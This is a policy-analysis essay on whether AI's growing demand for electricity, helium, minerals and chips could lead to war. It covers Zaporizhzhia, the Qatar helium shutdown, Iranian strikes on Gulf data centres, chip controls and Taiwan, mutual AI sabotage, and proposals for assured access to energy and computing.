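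In August 2026, fighting cut the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant's only remaining external power line. World Nuclear News' *Zaporizhzhia reconnected to external power after 18 days* (2026) reports that the plant relied on diesel generators until Ukrainian technicians repaired the line under a local ceasefire. It was the seventh ceasefire the International Atomic Energy Agency had arranged there. The plant lost the line again in November and got it back on 5 December, after another truce. Russia has held the plant for more than four years, but it sells no electricity from it and still needs Ukraine's cooperation to keep it safe.

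Even a working plant would earn much less than a large oil field. If Zaporizhzhia ran at 80 percent of its 5.7-gigawatt capacity, it would generate about 40 TWh a year, worth $2.4 billion at $60 a megawatt-hour. The captured oil field in the earlier example, which produced a million barrels a day, earned $14.6 billion a year after production costs.

Zaporizhzhia is close to the front line, so a captor might benefit more from a plant farther from the fighting. The best target would be a large dam near the border, because it needs no fuel and few workers. But dams are also vulnerable. Russian forces also captured the Kakhovka dam in 2022, and an explosion destroyed it the following year. Capturing a power plant can still help in a war by depriving the enemy of electricity. Such captures resemble Meierding's oil campaigns, in which armies go after energy during a war that began for other reasons.

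The best argument that leaders would seize power plants, even if they stood to lose more than they gained, is that they might think their survival depended on it. Japan's leaders in 1941 and Saddam Hussein in 1990 took enormous risks for that reason, and a government that believed a rival was about to gain a decisive lead in AI might feel the same. But Japan and Iraq attacked neighbours whose oil could relieve the problem they faced. A government that was behind in AI would have to connect captured power plants to data centres, repair whatever the fighting had damaged, and still find enough chips. It could probably get electricity faster by rationing its other users.

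The nearest historical case may be China's entry into the Korean War in 1950. Dams on the Yalu River, which separates China from North Korea, supplied power to Manchuria, and some Western officials thought China wanted to protect them. Historians now put much more weight on China's fear of having American forces on its border. Even if the dams played a part, China was worried about losing a supply it already had.

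### Minerals and equipment

Renewable power reduces the need for foreign fuel but increases the need for minerals and equipment, whose supply a few countries dominate. Overland expected this to be a limited problem. Most rare earths are fairly common in the earth's crust, manufacturers can often recycle materials or use less of them, and China's restrictions on exports to Japan in 2010 led other countries to invest in new supplies.

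Later events suggest that Overland was too optimistic about how quickly other suppliers would emerge. China's 2025 export controls on rare earths still caused shortages abroad, fifteen years after its dispute with Japan. China also dominates gallium refining, which some advanced electronics depend on, and restricted gallium exports in 2023. Van de Graaf reports that data centres could account for more than a tenth of gallium demand by 2030.

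A country that loses access to new equipment has more time to respond than one that loses its fuel. Suppose a country replaces 4 percent of its solar panels each year. If an exporter stops selling it panels for a year, the country loses at most about 4 percent of its solar power, whereas a gas plant stops when its fuel runs out. The country also loses any new capacity it had planned to add, which matters more for AI than for most industries because AI's electricity use is growing so fast.

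In their review of the literature, Vakulchuk and colleagues report that scholars expect conflicts over renewables to be small and non-violent, and those over fossil fuels to be large and violent. This summarises scholars' expectations and is not a count of actual conflicts. Overland expects countries to compete mainly over technology and patents, much as mobile phone makers do. *The Geopolitics of Renewables*, by Scholten, Bazilian and colleagues, also stresses how different renewable systems are from fossil fuels. Overland co-wrote both that paper and the review, so the three sources are not independent.

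### If AI used a third of the world's electricity

Suppose AI used a third of the world's electricity, far beyond any current forecast. If everything else used 30,000 TWh a year, AI would use 15,000 TWh, about thirty times what all data centres used in 2025.

If gas supplied all of this, power plants would need roughly 2,900 billion cubic metres a year, about two-thirds of the world's current gas use and five times the LNG trade. Many countries would then depend heavily on a few exporters, and some would have reason to fear a cut-off. If solar power supplied it instead, the panels would cover about 150,000 square kilometres, or 0.1 percent of the world's land. Most large countries could find the space, though the panels would also need a great many batteries.

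Whether new supply could meet demand would depend on how fast demand grew. If annual demand rose by 15,000 TWh over thirty years, generation would have to grow by 500 TWh each year, which is less than the current annual increase in solar generation. If the same rise took five years, generation would have to grow by 3,000 TWh each year, about three times the current annual growth from all sources. Builders could not keep up with that, so there would be severe shortages, and the premise that new supply can't meet demand would be true for a time.

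Chips would probably be in short supply too. Data centres using 15,000 TWh a year would draw about 1,700 gigawatts constantly. If each gigawatt of data centres costs $40 billion, including the chips, the total is $68 trillion, more than half of the world's annual economic output. If the equipment lasts five years, that is $13.6 trillion a year, about fifteen times the $0.9 trillion that the electricity would cost at $60 a megawatt-hour.

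Companies with such expensive equipment would pay several times the normal price for electricity rather than leave the equipment idle. Their demand would therefore be inelastic, and Acemoglu and colleagues found that scarcity makes a resource more tempting to seize when demand is inelastic. But companies can generate more electricity almost anywhere, a substitute that oil lacked in the Acemoglu model. If new solar power with batteries costs $120 a megawatt-hour, the price of electricity can stay above that only until companies have built enough solar and batteries.

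Seizing foreign power plants would be a poor way to get electricity for AI. Nearly all of them already supply homes and factories, so a conqueror could power its data centres only by taking electricity from the people it had just conquered. A government willing to use force over AI would have more reason to target chip factories, or a rival's data centres, than its neighbours' electricity.

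## Indirect routes from AI's energy demand to conflict

AI's demand for energy could contribute to a war even if no state tries to capture a power plant. It could enrich governments that export fuel, or make chip factories depend on gas that must pass through a war zone. It could also affect how fast a country's AI programme advances, and so how threatening that programme looks to a rival.

### Fuel prices and exporters' income

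If data centres burn more gas, the price may rise and exporters may earn more, which may change how some of them behave. The International Gas Union, an industry body, estimates that data centres could need about 60 billion cubic metres more gas a year by 2035, according to Oilfield Technology. That is about 1.4 percent of current world use.

Suppose that when the price rises by 1 percent, producers supply 0.3 percent more gas and other customers use 0.2 percent less. The price would then have to rise by about 2.8 percent (1.4 ÷ 0.5) to free enough gas for the data centres. A country that earns $50 billion a year from gas would earn an extra $1.4 billion. If producers and customers responded half as strongly, the price would rise by 5.6 percent. By comparison, European gas prices rose by 50 to 60 percent in the first weeks of the war on Iran, according to *Energy volatility is turning AI's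 power demand into a near term US challenge* (Wang, 2026).

Exporters may not see even this small increase, because new LNG projects should add several times as much gas as data centres will need. Investors don't seem to expect a windfall either. The IEA studied share prices since the launch of ChatGPT and found no sign that AI demand would lift the energy sector as a whole. The companies whose value had become more closely tied to AI were mainly makers of gas turbines and electrical equipment, along with some nuclear companies and start-ups, and few of these are in petrostates.

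AI could affect prices more by speeding up economic growth. At the top of the IEA's range, this would raise world energy demand in 2035 by 4 percent. If demand for gas rose in proportion, its price would rise by 8 percent under the same assumptions. Growth would also raise demand for oil, which data centres hardly use.

It is much less clear how exporters would react, since the studies of oil prices disagree about whether high prices make exporters more or less aggressive. If Hendrix is right that they become more aggressive, and gas works like oil, a 2.8 percent price rise would mean about 0.7 percent more disputes. Thirty petrostates averaging 0.69 disputes a year each would together have one extra dispute every seven years, probably a minor one. If Blankenship and colleagues are right, there would be slightly fewer disputes.

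*Petro-Myths and Petro-Realities* suggests that small clashes over oil could become more common whether prices rise or fall. Higher prices slightly increase the incentive to clash over a disputed field. Lower prices make people in exporting countries angry with their governments, which may then seek a dispute with another country. Meierding's example is Nicolás Maduro, who denounced ExxonMobil's development of Guyana's oil partly to distract Venezuelans from their collapsing economy. But AI's direct effect on oil prices is probably too small to matter much either way.

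### Gas and helium from the Gulf

AI also depends on a few materials that come from a small number of places. One is helium, a by-product of some gas fields. Chip factories use it for cooling and leak detection, and they have no substitute for it on a large scale.

On 2 March 2026 the state company QatarEnergy stopped producing LNG and related products after attacks on its plants. Caixin's *Qatar Helium Shutdown Adds New Risk to Chip Supply Chain* (2026) reported that this disrupted about 30 percent of the world's helium supply. Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) gave the same figure in November.

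Taiwan was especially exposed. It makes more than 90 percent of the world's most advanced AI chips, according to CSIS's *The Iran Conflict Illuminates Taiwan's Unique Energy Security Challenge*. In 2025 it got about 86 percent of its helium and 34 percent of its LNG from Qatar, and the Qatari LNG generated about 16 percent of its electricity (Simorre (2026), in *Crisis in the Strait of Hormuz*). Taiwan's gas storage holds only about 12 days' supply, which could replace the missing Qatari gas for about 35 days (12 ÷ 0.34) if every other shipment arrived on time.

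Taiwan avoided a shortage by paying for more gas. Suppliers redirected cargoes from the United States and Australia, including some bound for Japan and South Korea. Those two countries reportedly cooperated, partly because they needed Taiwan to keep making chips. Simorre reports that Taiwan's state gas importer expected to spend an extra $6.5 billion on gas and oil by June or July. The government also asked for more power from a coal plant and moved to restart nuclear reactors. In May it said there had been no electricity shortages since the war began and that it had enough gas through September (Bloomberg's *Taiwan Estimates It Has Enough Gas Supply Through September* (2026)).

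The helium shortage caused less trouble than helium's lack of substitutes might suggest. The chipmaker TSMC had expanded its recycling after a shortage in 2021, and it can now recover up to 80 to 90 percent of the helium it uses. Other suppliers also filled part of the gap. Wang (2026), in *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*, reported from customs data that by July the United States had become the leading source of helium and similar gases for all three. The price of helium nearly doubled in some cases, but large manufacturers could afford it because helium is a very small part of the cost of an advanced chip. Smaller firms without recycling equipment had more difficulty.

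Russia imposed temporary controls on helium exports in April, and China banned helium exports on 10 July. Hsiao (2026), in *China's temporary helium export ban signals fears of a prolonged Middle East supply squeeze*, took the ban as a sign that China did not expect the risk to pass quickly. The United States, the largest producer, had finished selling off its national helium system in 2024. In October 2026 it declared helium a critical material, which makes more federal financing available to producers (St. John, 2026, *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors*).

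In this case a war caused the shortages, which did not lead to another war. Dependence could still lead to one if a government used force to reopen a supply route or took advantage of a rival's shortage to attack. China did try to take advantage of Taiwan's position, but only by proposing unification as a solution to Taiwan's energy problems. A Taiwanese deputy minister called the proposal "impossible", according to AmCham Taiwan's *Energy Security Returns to the Forefront* (2026).

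### Data centres as targets

Early on 1 March, the second day of the war, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates. A drone also landed near a third, in Bahrain, and damaged it. Amazon confirmed all three incidents (Bloomberg, *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain*, 2026). *Drones Hit Persian Gulf Data Centers* describes this as possibly the first time anyone had targeted data centres in a war.

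The attacks interrupted banking, payments, food delivery and other services in the region. *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026) reported that the disruption was otherwise limited because Amazon spreads its services over many sites and told customers to move their work elsewhere. In September, Amazon said it could not restore data held only in one of its three zones in the Emirates, and its Bahrain region was effectively offline (Haranas, 2026, *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). By then, most customers had restored their operations in other regions.

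Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had attacked Amazon because it supported the US military. The claim is plausible, though one would expect them to say this about a strike on a civilian company. The US military uses Amazon's servers to run an unclassified version of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and Claude was part of a system that helped select more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war. The United States has not said whether the strikes affected its operations, and no published evidence shows that the damaged buildings were used for military work.

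In April the Guards threatened the "complete and utter annihilation" of Stargate UAE, the large AI campus under construction in Abu Dhabi. TNW's *Iran threatens to destroy OpenAI's $30bn Stargate data centre in Abu Dhabi* (2026) reports that they would do so if the United States attacked Iranian civilian infrastructure. Iran was using the campus as leverage because it was expensive, American companies had a stake in it, and nobody could move it. Small Wars Journal's *Iran's Stargate Threat* (2026) argues that such facilities are now likely targets because allied militaries increasingly rely on AI.

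Data centres did not cause the war. The United States and Israel attacked Iran over other matters, and Iran retaliated against many kinds of target in the Gulf. If Amazon had never built data centres there, the war would still have started, and the drones would have hit something else. Similarly, Iraq and Iran attacked hundreds of merchant ships in the 1980s, but they had not gone to war over shipping.

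Data centres could become a cause of war in other circumstances. If an army depended on a few large sites to choose its targets, its enemy would have a reason to strike them at the start of a crisis, before they could be used. An attack on a foreign-owned site could also bring in a country that had stayed out of the fighting. Both dangers are greater when computing is concentrated in one place. The IEA reports that some of the largest data centres under construction have planned investments of $20 billion to $50 billion each, and that the risk of physical attack may influence where companies build new ones. But the strikes on Amazon also showed that most customers can move their work quickly, which makes a surprise attack on a data centre less useful.

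### Chip controls and Taiwan

In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. It has changed the rules several times since. Japan and the Netherlands, which make much of the equipment, added their own restrictions. Some people compare these controls with the oil embargo that preceded Japan's attack in 1941.

The chip restrictions on China resemble the oil restrictions on Japan in several ways. In both cases, a small group of countries controls something that a rising power badly wants and can't yet make enough of. The group tightened its restrictions in stages, and each stage gave the buyer more reason to distrust it. The best alternative source is also close by, as the Dutch East Indies were for Japan. For China, that source is Taiwan, where TSMC makes almost all of the specialised chips that Van de Graaf calls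 a strategic choke point.

But a chip keeps working for years, whereas oil is gone once it is burned. Japan was burning its reserves and knew roughly when its fleet would stop. Suppose China has 100 units of computing power, loses 20 a year as chips wear out, and makes 30 a year itself. Even with no imports, it has 110 units after a year. If a rival's computing power doubles from 1,000 to 2,000 in the same year, China falls from a tenth of the rival's level to about a twentieth. China is falling behind, but there is no date on which its economy or armed forces would stop.

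Capturing Taiwan would also be a poor way to get chips. Japan could repair damaged oil wells and resume pumping, but TSMC's factories need thousands of specialists, as well as machines, software, spare parts and chemicals from countries that would stop supplying them. The factories also need a great deal of electricity, and Taiwan imports about 96 percent of its energy. And China, unlike Japan, can retaliate without fighting, as it did by restricting rare earth exports in 2025.

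A government that could not use Taiwan's factories might still want to deny them to others. Huawei makes roughly one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia, but unlike Nvidia, it mostly doesn't rely on Taiwan. If production in Taiwan stopped, the United States would lose far more new chips than China would. Export controls strengthen this motive by reducing what China gets from Taiwan in peacetime. This is consistent with Copeland's theory of trade expectations, which holds that a country that expects to be refused a good has less to lose by disrupting its supply. But China still buys large numbers of less advanced chips from Taiwan, and a war would endanger most of China's other trade.

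Energy matters here mainly because Taiwan's dependence on imported fuel makes it easier to coerce. CSIS reports that TSMC uses 9 percent of Taiwan's electricity and may use 15 percent by about 2030. It also describes how China could cut off Taiwan's fuel through a quarantine or blockade, without invading. A Taiwanese research institute estimates that the island could last more than 40 days without imports if it used all its fuel stocks and renewable power. Demand for AI chips makes it harder to extend that time, because each new chip factory increases the amount of electricity the stocks must supply.

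However, China has claimed Taiwan since 1949, long before AI chips were made there, and its leaders would want unification even if Taiwan made no chips. Chips and electricity could affect when and how China acts and how hard the United States resists, but they are unlikely to be the main reason for a war.

### Attacks to stop a rival's AI programme

A state might attack a rival's AI programme because it expects the rival to gain an irreversible lead. This is a commitment problem because the rival can't credibly promise not to use its new power later.

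The best-known version of this argument is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They expect that if one state came close to dominating the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. The methods range from covert cyberattacks on training runs, through open cyberattacks on power plants or cooling systems, to bombing data centres. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction. They think it could keep the peace, because no state would race for dominance if it expected others to wreck the attempt.

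Critics such as Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), doubt the analogy with nuclear deterrence. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but governments can't easily tell how close a rival is to a decisive advance in AI, or agree on what would count as one. Sabotage may also delay a programme by only a few months, particularly if the rival has copies of its models and spare data centres. And deterrence by sabotage requires a state to attack first, rather than retaliate as it would under nuclear deterrence.

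The uncertainty affects which kinds of attack seem worthwhile. Suppose a government thinks a rival has a probability p of gaining a permanent lead, and it rates the harm from that lead at 100 and the harm from a war at 60. Bombing the rival's data centres has a 50 percent chance of preventing the lead and a 50 percent chance of starting a war. On average, bombing prevents 50p of harm and causes 30, so it is worthwhile only if p is above 60 percent. Covert sabotage that works equally well but has only a 10 percent chance of starting a war causes 6 on average, so it is worthwhile once p is above 12 percent. Governments are therefore likely to try covert sabotage long before they consider bombing. The danger is that the victim discovers the sabotage and takes it for the start of a more serious attack.

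States have preventively attacked nuclear programmes. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in 2025, but neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons. In the early 1960s the United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme but held back, even though China had no bomb until 1964. An attack on American or Chinese data centres today would be far riskier than any of these because both countries have nuclear weapons.

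Energy affects this danger even though the states would not be fighting over it. Electricity is one of the limits on how fast an AI programme can grow, so a country that solves its power shortage may alarm its rivals sooner. At present this applies more to the United States than to China, which is short of chips rather than power. Large power supplies and cooling equipment also make a data centre easy to find in satellite images. That could help a saboteur, but it could also reassure a rival that no secret project exists or help inspectors check an agreement.

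### Talk of an energy race

Meierding warns in *Petro-Myths and Petro-Realities* that belief in oil wars could eventually cause one. Governments that expect others to seize oil may try to secure their own supplies by restricting trade. This antagonises other countries and makes oil harder to buy, until some government concludes that it has to fight. She also advises asking who benefits from the belief in oil wars. Twenty years before *Resource Wars*, Klare argued that the need to protect imported raw materials was merely a justification for expanding the US navy.

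Officials often describe energy for AI as a contest. Fatih Birol, the head of the IEA, said that countries with secure, affordable and rapid access to electricity "will be one step ahead" (IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*). The White House called its July 2025 plan for AI *Winning the Race*, and much of it concerns power plants, grids and data centres. When the United States put helium on its critical list, Assistant Energy Secretary Audrey Robertson linked the decision to American competitiveness and energy security, "which we believe is national security".

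So far this language has mostly supported building things at home. The White House plan calls for faster permits and a bigger grid, and the helium decision helps domestic producers. Racing to build is much less dangerous than racing to control resources, because China can build a solar farm without taking energy from the United States. The two countries do compete for some equipment, but its manufacturers can expand.

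The trade restrictions fit Meierding's warning better, though none clearly began with a belief that other states were about to seize resources. The same White House plan calls for stricter enforcement of chip controls, which are meant to slow China's military and AI progress. China has restricted rare earths in response to American tariffs and controls, and both China and Russia have held back helium after a real shortage. China's helium ban comes closest to what Meierding warned about, since it was a precaution against future scarcity that made helium scarcer for everyone else. Japan and South Korea did the opposite when they let gas go to Taiwan while they were short of it themselves.

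### Assured access to energy and computing

A government that trusts its suppliers has less reason to hoard or fight. Just Security's *Combatting AI Coercion and the Unexpected Climate Dividend* proposes agreements that would protect countries from losing access to AI, modelled on the IEA's system of emergency oil stocks and joint action. The article also recommends pooling electricity between neighbouring countries, building more wind and solar power, and placing some computing in trusted foreign countries.

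Stockpiles are the most dependable part of the model, because a country that already holds oil doesn't have to rely on others' promises. The same approach would work for helium, and the head of Taiwan's semiconductor association has suggested a strategic reserve. It works less well for computing, because a country can store spare chips but not time on a foreign data centre. If the host cuts off access, the country loses that computing power immediately.

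Such promises could be more credible if two countries hosted data for each other, because each would then have a reason not to break the agreement. In February 2025 France and the United Arab Emirates signed a framework for a one-gigawatt data centre in France, joint investment of up to $50 billion, and "virtual data embassies" in both countries. But an agreement with a host doesn't protect data from a third country's drones, which have already affected Amazon's customers in the Gulf, so a government would also need copies of its data elsewhere.

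The proposed agreements are between like-minded states, which were already unlikely to fight each other, and they could make the countries left out more mistrustful. Agreements between the United States and China would reduce the risk of war more, but they are much harder to reach because each side suspects the other would use any supplies it gets to pull ahead. The two governments have managed limited exchanges, such as the one in late 2025 that suspended China's broadest rare-earth controls for a year. A one-year exchange secures supplies only briefly, but it requires much less trust than a permanent promise, and each side can stop if the other cheats.
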